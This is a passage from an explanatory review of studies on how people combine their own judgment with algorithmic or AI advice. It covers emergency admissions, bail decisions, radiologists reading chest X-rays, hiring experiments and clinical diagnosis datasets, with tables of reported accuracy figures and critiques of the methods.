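The test compares physicians with algorithms that use these nine inputs, some of which the score sorts into broad bands. A physician could therefore pass by looking at exact laboratory values, which a better algorithm could also use, although Alur and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the inputs. They also point out that the score omits some information altogether, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

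Admission may also affect the recorded outcome. If a patient goes home and the bleeding stops by itself, the record shows no adverse outcome. If admitted, the same patient might have received urgent treatment, which would count as an adverse outcome. This would favour the physicians in the test even if they had no extra information. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment, and that readmissions reveal many mistaken discharges. Both facts reduce the problem but don't rule it out.

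Passing the test means that the physicians' decisions would add value under some payoff, which need not be the hospital's own. The test also requires patients with matching data, who are hard to find when the data are images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look alike to every algorithm in a chosen class. Within a group, each algorithm's predictions have almost no covariance with the state, so none has a much lower squared error than a constant forecast. If an expert's judgment does covary with the state, a straight-line formula based on that judgment lowers the squared error by

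Cov(judgment, state)² / Var(judgment).

A judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the gain over every algorithm in the class is at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance for the "almost".

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive label to the same 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, so their labels could not show which of these patients had the condition. The published rates imply that 106 did and 42 did not.

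| | Sick patients identified (of 106) | Healthy patients identified (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues score this group by a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who labels all patients alike, as the algorithms do here, so all three radiologists beat every algorithm. By number of correct diagnoses, two radiologists beat the algorithms by one patient each and the other falls short by nine. The radiologists' information is more useful if a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case, because it is then better to call a patient healthy whenever the chance of that is above one third. That chance is 28% in the group as a whole, but 51%, 41% and 53% among the patients whom radiologists 1, 2 and 3 respectively call healthy,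 so all three would improve on the algorithms.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so any advantage came from reading the image better. But the correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent advantage may come from habits that radiologists share and the algorithms lack.

In another test, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Alur and colleagues built a predictor from 33 features of the photographs. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. People's guesses still helped separate successes from failures among photographs that the predictor rated about the same.

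In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the same emergency-room data. The 2,893 training patients fall into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most of these groups contain only a handful of patients. Grouping patients that no small decision tree can distinguish gives seven groups, which are large enough to study. Physicians' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the forecasts for 724 other patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

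A hospital could still use the groups to decide which patients need a physician's judgment. In each group, it can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the physician decide, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy leaves a single group to the physicians and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients with adverse outcomes and 53.6% of those without, whereas the physicians admitted 77.0% of those without. But admitting everyone with a score above 2 does nearly as well, with corresponding rates of 97% and 57% in the full sample. Most of the improvement over the physicians therefore seems to come from being less cautious, which requires no information from them. The policy's results may also be overstated, because Alur and colleagues compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients. They caution that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines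 call for admitting at least 99% of patients with adverse outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these methods require data on the state in each past case, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone observes that state. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. The problem arises there because researchers can observe whether a released defendant is linked to a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

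Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 who make a good impression in court, and six of them commit crimes. Of the 40 she jails, 12 would have committed crimes if released. An algorithm trained on the released defendants estimates everyone's risk at 10%, so it predicts that only four of the 40 jailed defendants would have committed crimes. The judge has useful information that the file lacks, but nobody can tell this from the record, because it contains outcomes only for the defendants she released.

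Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the lack of release outcomes for jailed defendants by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. An analyst can have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them all. Since the two judges see similar defendants, the analyst can compare the crime rate of those 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. The method cannot evaluate the release of people whom even lenient judges jail.

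In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as racial disparities or violent crime. The researchers found that violent crime also fell, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The case files therefore held information that the judges were not using well. These results don't show whether the judges had information that could improve the algorithm.

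Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness or leniency alone would not make a judge look better or worse. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from differences between judges with similar caseloads. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

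The better judges seem to have had useful private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the information on file. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, so the other information they used was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

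An analysis that pooled all the judges would have missed this. If the record shows only that some judge overrode the algorithm, the best policy is probably to ignore the override. If it also names the judge, it becomes worthwhile to follow the overrides of one judge in ten, provided there are enough cases to tell which one.

A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues using the example of loans, where only approved applicants can repay or default. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 applicants to loan officers working alone and 100 to officers with AI advice. The officers working alone approve 60, of whom 50 repay. Those with advice approve 70, of whom 58 repay. Random assignment gives both sets of officers about the same number of good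 borrowers, so those with advice turned away about eight fewer good borrowers, even though nobody knows how many either set turned away in total.

The trial cannot determine how well the AI system would do alone. Suppose that, out of every 100 applicants, it would approve 15 whom the officers refused. Nobody knows whether those 15 would repay. Each is either a good borrower the officers wrongly refused or a bad one the AI system would wrongly accept. If either mistake counts as one point, the difference between the officers' score and the AI system's could lie anywhere in a range 30 points wide per 100 applicants. Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow such ranges by combining the outcomes from both arms of the trial.

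The X-ray demonstration probably has a milder version of the same problem. Its state comes from blood tests, which doctors usually order when they suspect something, so the estimates may not hold for untested patients.

### How much of the available gain people realised

Guo and colleagues also compared attainable and actual gains in records of 1,088 people who worked on four tasks and gave their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI system's confidence. The table shows how much the AI advice could have reduced the squared error of someone making the best use of the first answers, and how much the error actually fell.

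| Task | Most the AI advice could add | Error before advice | Error after advice | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that complementary information value predicts how much advice improves people's performance, but it does so only roughly in these tasks. Performance improved most on the two tasks with the most to gain, but it improved less than half as much on the census task as on the cities task, even though the census task had more to gain. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, such as how much people trusted the advice.

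People achieved at most 37% of the available gain in the cities task and 12% in the census task. These are upper limits because the first answers may have been miscalibrated. Correcting any miscalibration would have reduced the error even without advice, so the total possible improvement was at least as large as the table's first column of figures shows.

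## Experiments that change what the advice contains

To test whether making advice more complementary improves decisions, an experiment can keep the task fixed and randomly assign people to different kinds of advice.

### Two equally accurate models of house prices

Guo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each person estimated the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then saw an AI prediction for each house and could revise the estimate. Four features were easy to interpret: the year of construction, the living area, the number of fireplaces and the size of the garage. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, by rescaling them and calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could see the numbers but had little idea what they meant.

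One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to bring its accuracy down to the second's. Both then had an R² of 0.81, meaning they explained 81% of the variation in prices, and their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. But the researchers' estimates of complementary information value differed. For someone who already made the best use of people's own guesses, the six-feature model could lower the average error by an estimated 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature model.

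People's average error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the other. The 95% intervals overlap (5.99 to 6.50 and 5.68 to 6.24), and the difference was not significant (p = 0.555, corrected for multiple tests). Guo and colleagues conclude that the more complementary model led to greater improvement, but these figures don't establish that.

Both reductions are larger than the models' complementary value because advice can also correct mistakes in how people use the information they already see. With the four-feature model, at least four of the six points must have come from such corrections. That would explain why the two models helped about equally.

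### Explanations of what people have missed

Adding explanations also changes what advice contains. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people worked on three tasks with AI systems about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. One possible reason is that an ordinary explanation gives reasons for the prediction without showing whether the person has already considered them.

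Guo and colleagues designed an explanation that does indicate this. It builds on SHAP, a common method that uses Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. For one house in the experiment, the model predicted $134,900, and the display showed that having no fireplace lowered this figure by $13,300 while Feature X raised it by $4,800.

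The new method, ILIV-SHAP, divides a gain in payoff among the features, instead of a price. It first computes what the model would predict from only some of the features. Then it calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with that partial prediction and a person's own estimate, on houses for which the full prediction is the one shown. A feature's credit is the average gain in payoff from adding it to the others. A feature that changes the prediction a lot can therefore receive little credit if people's estimates already reflect it.

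The researchers calculated the credits using estimates they had collected from other people before the experiment. One group saw ordinary SHAP values, with a feature highlighted if its credit was worth at least 25 cents of a participant's accuracy bonus. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
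| Four-feature model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The highlights improved the result by about one point over either alternative with the six-feature model, but worsened it by about the same amount with the four-feature model. The six-feature model's small overall lead comes entirely from the group with highlights, since the four-feature model helped slightly more in the other two groups. People may need to be told where the new information is before they can use it, but adding highlights to a model with little new information could do harm.

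These differences are also less certain than they look. The published intervals match those calculated by treating all 840 estimates in a group as independent, although the estimates came from only 70 people. If some people generally gain more from advice than others, the true uncertainty is larger.

The study measures augmentation, which is improvement over the person alone. Augmentation doesn't require the teams to beat the AI model, and the figures for the most improved group suggest that they did not. That group's final estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of 30.3% of the house's price. The model itself missed by 14.3% on average, so if it did about as well on the group's houses as on the whole set, the group must have missed by at least 16% on average. However, three-quarters of the group's estimates were within about 25% of the prediction, so a few wild estimates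 pull up the 30.3% average, and a typical participant may have done better than the model.

Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the complementary information themselves by disguising two features. In real work, both the person and the AI system may have private information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a related design in which an algorithm reveals only some of a case's features. The best features to reveal depend on how the decision-maker interprets them.

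### Recommendations designed around what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, changed the recommendations. They asked 1,083 people to make 25 hiring decisions each about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone who knew only the role could be right 76% of the time by hiring everyone except the communications applicants, and the best algorithm using only personality type was also right 76% of the time.

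That algorithm recommends rejecting type A and hiring everyone else. Some of its accuracy comes from engineers, but the person needs no help judging them. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore built a complementary algorithm that leaves engineers out of the calculation and recommends whatever is right for most of the other applicants of each type. It also recommends rejecting type E, but otherwise gives the same advice.

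The published percentages and rules fit a pool in which each type has two engineering applicants, two for sales and one for communications. On that assumption, three of the five type E applicants are good (both engineers and the communications applicant), so "hire" is right more often than "reject". But the person will hire the engineers anyway, and "reject" is right for two of the remaining three. Changing the recommendation for type E from "hire" to "reject" lowers the algorithm's own accuracy from 76% to 72% but raises the best attainable accuracy of a person who also knows the role from 84% to 92%.

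Two more versions made no recommendation for applicants of types B and C. The role alone determines which of these applicants are good, because those applying for sales are good and those applying for communications are not. The best attainable figures in the table assume the same pool of applicants.

| Recommendations | Best attainable accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 69.5% |
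| Most accurate: reject A, hire the rest | 84% | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on B and C | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary: reject A and E, hire the rest | 92% | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on B and C | 96% | 80.1% |

People using the most accurate algorithm did no better than that algorithm alone. With each of the other three versions, they did significantly better than both unaided people and the most accurate algorithm alone, a result called complementarity. The algorithm that was less accurate on its own helped people more because its advice was right more often in the cases where they needed it.

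People still did much worse than they could have. Without advice, they tended to hire applicants for each role about as often as such applicants were good. Since 60% of the sales applicants were good, hiring 60% of them at random would be the right decision for only 52%, whereas hiring them all would be right for 60%. When the complementary version gave no recommendation on types B and C, the attainable accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but actual accuracy did not improve. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people lose accuracy when a rule becomes too complex. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the results were stronger among those who passed.

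The participants could consult a chart of all the applicants and the algorithm's rule throughout, and the designers knew exactly how role, personality and ability were related. A firm usually knows none of this, but it may have a record of its managers' unaided decisions and the outcomes. For that case, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm to find decisions that managers tend to get wrong and to recommend the opposite of what they would choose. Their argument assumes that managers are more willing to accept advice on those decisions, which is plausible when mistakes come from uncertainty but less so when a manager is confidently wrong.

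### Which predictions to show and which cases to automate

A designer can also take some decisions away from people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, study how to choose which cases to automate and how much of the AI prediction to show people in the rest. Their method relies on one function, V(x), which is the share of cases that people classify correctly after learning that the AI system gives a calibrated probability of x. Automation is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so a case should go to a person who sees the prediction only if

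V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x).

If V is convex, people should see the exact probability in these cases, because spreading out the probabilities raises the average of a convex function. Chen and Waggoner's proof that information has value uses the same reasoning. If people stop making an effort when the AI system is confident, V may not be convex, and vaguer advice can then be better. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, so that "70%" has the same effect whether it describes one case or an average over several.

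To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave of each statement being true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% for GPT-4o alone, but the gap varied widely with the probability GPT-4o gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

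V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the high-confidence cases and show people the exact probability in the others. In a second stage, 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five policies. The table also includes GPT-4o alone for comparison.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without predictions | 68.9% |
| People judge every statement and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
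| People judge every statement and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o judges every statement | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o judges confident cases, people judge the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o judges confident cases, people judge the rest and see the exact probability | 74.9% |

The first-stage estimates predicted the results of all five policies to within 1.6 percentage points. The best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points (p < 0.001), but almost all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and GPT-4o. Showing people GPT-4o's predictions for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's confidence was low in these cases, so its predictions gave people little information. When people judged every statement and saw GPT-4o's predictions, they did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

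There was also little more to gain. Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to make the best use of both people's reported probabilities and GPT-4o's, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The best policy nearly matched this, and even the version that withheld GPT-4o's predictions from people came within 0.6 points of it. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, a person who used the complementary recommendations perfectly could have gained 16 points over the role alone. How much advice can help depends on what information each side has, so neither result can be applied to a new task without measuring that first.

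Participants could have used the predictions better, mainly by trusting themselves less. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the underuse of AI predictions would add only 0.1. Two of the three authors had found the opposite pattern in earlier work with radiologists. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o's prediction was certain than when it was 50%, but this only modestly affected the quality of their own information.

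In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if the older GPT-4o were replaced with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, the new model alone is correct on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

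These figures are projections from the behaviour of the 2024 participants, and assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. That would leave people even fewer errors to correct.

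### Withholding advice that does harm

In many settings, a person must make every decision, but a designer can choose when to show advice. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) train a program to make this choice. For each case, the program estimates people's error rate without the advice minus their error rate with it. Unlike complementary information value, this difference can be negative, because it depends on what people actually do with the advice. If the designer can show advice only a limited number of times, the best policy is to show it where the difference is largest, and never where it is negative.

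The researchers first tested the program on recorded decisions. When people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, their accuracy was about 79% without advice, 76% when they always saw it, and 81% with the best selective setting. For the noisy photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used, the advice was a short list of likely labels, which usually helped. Accuracy was about 77% without the list, 85% when people always saw it, and 86% with the best selective policy.

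A simpler policy, which shows advice whenever a prediction model is unsure of the answer, never did better than giving people the emails without advice. This policy selects the hard cases, but people don't necessarily use advice well on those.

Giacchetta and colleagues then recruited 545 people to classify 20 emails or photographs each. The program decided when to show advice to some people, while others could request it up to 6 or 14 times. On the photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the program chose and 77% when they chose for themselves (p = 0.025). On the emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference.

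The difference between the tasks may come from how people treat advice they didn't ask for. On the emails the program had selected, people followed the advice 96% of the time if they had requested it but only 85% if they hadn't. If the program had imposed its advice whenever it showed any, accuracy on the emails would have been 85%. The participants' overrides therefore did more harm than good, as they did with GPT-4o's confident predictions. However, the study was not designed to test this explanation, and people may also have had other reasons to trust the advice less.

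Another option is to show people no advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure did better than AI advice in every dataset studied, and in almost every case where the AI system explained its judgment. Berger and colleagues argue that this is because people can't tell right advice from wrong advice well enough to benefit from choosing whether to follow it.

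The procedure amounts to a majority vote of three in which the third vote is needed only when the first two disagree. If each voter is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the two people find the same cases difficult. Some of the advantage comes from adding a second person, whose time a hospital or firm would have to pay for.

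People can still improve on advice they see first. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares three ways of managing stock, all starting from the output of a standard inventory algorithm. In the first, a person makes the final decision; in the second, a language model does; and in the third, a person decides after seeing the language model's proposal. Averaged over three versions of the task, the third method scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the other two, a gain of about 10% (p = 0.0001). This is complementarity with a language model, but it is unclear from the averages whether people knew something the model lacked or mainly caught its occasional bad orders.

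## Studies of physicians working with AI

Physicians have years of training in the tasks that researchers give them, and they often have information about a patient that an AI system lacks. Both should help a physician and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability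 and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work under several conditions, because radiologists differ greatly in skill and comparing separate groups would have required a very large sample. Of the radiologists, 159 read 60 cases each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 each read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases each without AI and then again with it.

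Most of these findings have no definitive test. The researchers therefore counted a finding as present if five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, gave it an average probability above 50%. This standard treats any habits that radiologists share as correct, and it puts the AI system at a disadvantage because the radiologists knew the history. The main results held under several other standards, including one based on the judgments of the other participants.

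The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. The AI system had an AUC of 0.85. A statistical model that combined its prediction with one radiologist's judgment had an AUC of 0.88, so the two sources contained complementary information. Among patients with similar AI predictions, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the finding.

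On average, the radiologists achieved none of this gain. Seeing the AI predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI system's by 18%, but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4% (p < 0.05), whether or not they also saw the AI predictions. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI predictions.

The average effect combines gains and losses that offset each other. AI advice helped when the AI system gave a finding a very low probability, and hurt when the predicted probability was near the middle of the scale. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of radiologists improved with AI.

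Part of the harm could come from the way the study measures error, as the absolute difference between the reported probability and the truth (0 or 1), which penalises justified uncertainty. If a patient has a 30% chance of disease, reporting 30% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting zero gives only 0.30. AI advice that rightly made a radiologist less sure would therefore count as harmful. However, the share of wrong treatment decisions also rose when the AI system was uncertain. When Agarwal and colleagues weighted missed findings more heavily than false alarms, the results still usually favoured radiologists working without AI.

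### Two mistakes in using the predictions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability for a patient with AI advice to the same radiologist's probability without it. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, on a scale where 1 is correct. The radiologists' own evidence got a weight of 0.88, and the AI evidence got 0.26. (The online workers in Kong and colleagues' study underweighted AI evidence to a similar degree.)

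Suppose that 20% of patients have a finding, and that a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 30% before seeing an AI prediction of 5%. If the two judgments were independent given the patient's condition, the correct combined probability would be about 8%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist lowers the 30% only to 24%.

Outright distrust doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI's predictions little weight. They had studied 50 example predictions before they began, and in a closing survey only 16% called the AI system inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy didn't significantly change the results.

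Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who gives AI evidence too little weight but makes no other mistake still moves towards the right answer, only not far enough. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own judgment came largely from the same image. This double-counting, which Amin and colleagues modelled, can push a radiologist in the wrong direction.

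Suppose now that the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and gives a probability of 60%, while the AI system gives 40%. Since 40% is well above the 20% average, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence should raise their own estimate to 80%. But the AI system's figure is based on the same shadow. If the system usually gives a higher figure for patients whom this radiologist rates at 60%, then 40% suggests that the shadow is less worrying than it looks, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to 65%, which is still a change in the wrong direction but a much smaller one.

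Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI prediction as independent. The table shows how AI advice changed the average error in each group and how that error would have changed if the radiologists had made the best use of both sources.

| Effect of treating the AI prediction as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with best use |
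|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero (+0.002). Best use would have lowered the error by about 0.077, roughly a third of its average of 0.22. Some of that reduction would not come from the AI system, because the benchmark also corrects any miscalibration in the radiologists' own probabilities.

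The evidence for double-counting comes from comparing three statistical models. The model in which radiologists completely ignore the overlap fitted the data far better than the two in which they allow for it. It was also the only one to reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. But it is a better guide to when AI advice does harm than to how much harm it does, because it underestimates the size of the effects. The underestimate is especially large in the first row of the table, where the model predicts an improvement of 0.018 instead of 0.095.

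Agarwal and colleagues report that later analyses of their data found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts how much a radiologist gains from using AI. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy did gain more.

Since the radiologists combined the sources badly, Agarwal and colleagues examined whether it would be better to divide the patients between them and the AI system. They did this for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI system should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI prediction. If radiologists used both sources perfectly and a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI system would decide only 21% of cases alone, and radiologists would use its predictions in the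 others. In the GPT-4o experiment with Wikipedia statements, most of the gain also came from dividing the cases.

These policies handle one finding at a time, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check the heart will also look at the lungs, so leaving the lungs to the AI system would save little of the radiologist's time.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied their error-correction conditions to seven sets of diagnoses by European clinicians. The clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw AI advice, then gave a final answer. The table shows how often the clinician's first answer, the AI answer and the final answer were right. The last two columns concern cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed and the clinician kept the first answer.

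| Task | Physician | AI | Team | Rightly kept own answer | Wrongly kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
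| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |

The teams achieved complementarity in the first three tasks. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the physicians, and their decisions to override it were wrong more often than right. The small-bowel teams came close to complementarity, with 21 fewer correct answers than the AI system out of 4,480.

Physicians improved on their first answers in all seven tasks, so every dataset shows augmentation. The size of that improvement does not explain which teams achieved complementarity. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points for gastrointestinal bleeding and 7.1 for heart tracings, where the teams did not achieve it, but by only 3.4 for colorectal lesions and 1.6 for ulcerative colitis, where they did. The main difference is the AI system's accuracy. In the three successful tasks, the AI was slightly less accurate than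 the physicians, so a small improvement on the physicians' first answers was enough for the team to outperform both the physicians and the AI working alone.

Campagner and colleagues' own counts are evidence against their description of the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages physicians from correcting its mistakes. In the four failed tasks, the physicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI system. For gastrointestinal bleeding, the AI system was right in 68% of disagreements, but the physicians followed it in only 30%. The physicians overrode the AI system too often, and in the wrong cases. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, likewise report that physicians reading MRI scans strongly tended to keep their first judgments.

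A stronger AI system also makes complementarity harder to achieve, because the more accurate the system is relative to the physician, the more often it is right when they disagree. The physician must therefore be more selective about overriding it to be right more often than wrong.

### Why 95% is out of reach for knee MRI

For knee MRI, the physician or the AI system was right in 95% of cases, but the teams were right in only 77%. The 95% includes every case in which the two disagreed, because one of two opposite answers to a yes-or-no question has to be right. It therefore means only that both were wrong in the other 5%, and the 18-point difference doesn't show that the physicians wasted complementary information.

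The share of cases in which at least one source is right is a poor measure of how much information the second source adds. The AI system was right in 80% of cases. If a coin toss replaced the physician's answer, it would be right by luck in half of the remaining 20%, so at least one of the two would be right in 90% of cases. But R(Z and S) would stay at 80%, because the coin adds no information to the AI answer.

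Reaching 95% would require knowing which party was right in all 507 disagreements. Someone who knew only that the two disagreed could do no better than follow the AI system every time, which gives 80%. The best attainable accuracy lies between these figures and depends on what else might distinguish the cases, such as the physician's confidence or the type of lesion. The published counts don't include that information.

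The physicians' final answer was right in 248 of the 507 disagreements (49%), about as often as if they had tossed a coin to decide which answer to follow. For spinal X-rays, the figure was 86%.

### How solid the three successes are

The spinal X-ray result is the most striking of the seven, but its source is unclear. Campagner and colleagues describe a study in which seven orthopaedic doctors read 12 X-rays, which would give 84 diagnoses, but their counts add up to 288.

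That number fits 16 doctors reading 18 X-rays, and the same research group ran studies of that size. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 227 of the doctors' 288 first diagnoses were right, exactly as in the reanalysis. But 233 of their final diagnoses were right, compared with 254 in the reanalysis, and they saw only similar past cases, not an AI diagnosis. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) describes another study with 16 clinicians and 18 X-rays, in which the clinicians did see AI diagnoses, along with heat maps of the areas that influenced them. The reanalysis's counts may come from that study or from a related one.

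If 16 doctors each read the same 18 X-rays, the AI system's 64 wrong answers come from just four images. The doctors' first answers were right 78% of the time on those four and 79% on the others, so these images were about as hard for them as the rest. The result could have been quite different with four other images, so the evidence is much weaker than the total of 288 diagnoses makes it look.

The totals for two other tasks don't match their descriptions either. The knee MRI task has 1,548 diagnoses instead of 1,440, which would fit 129 scans rather than the stated 120, and the heart tracing task has 840 instead of 420.

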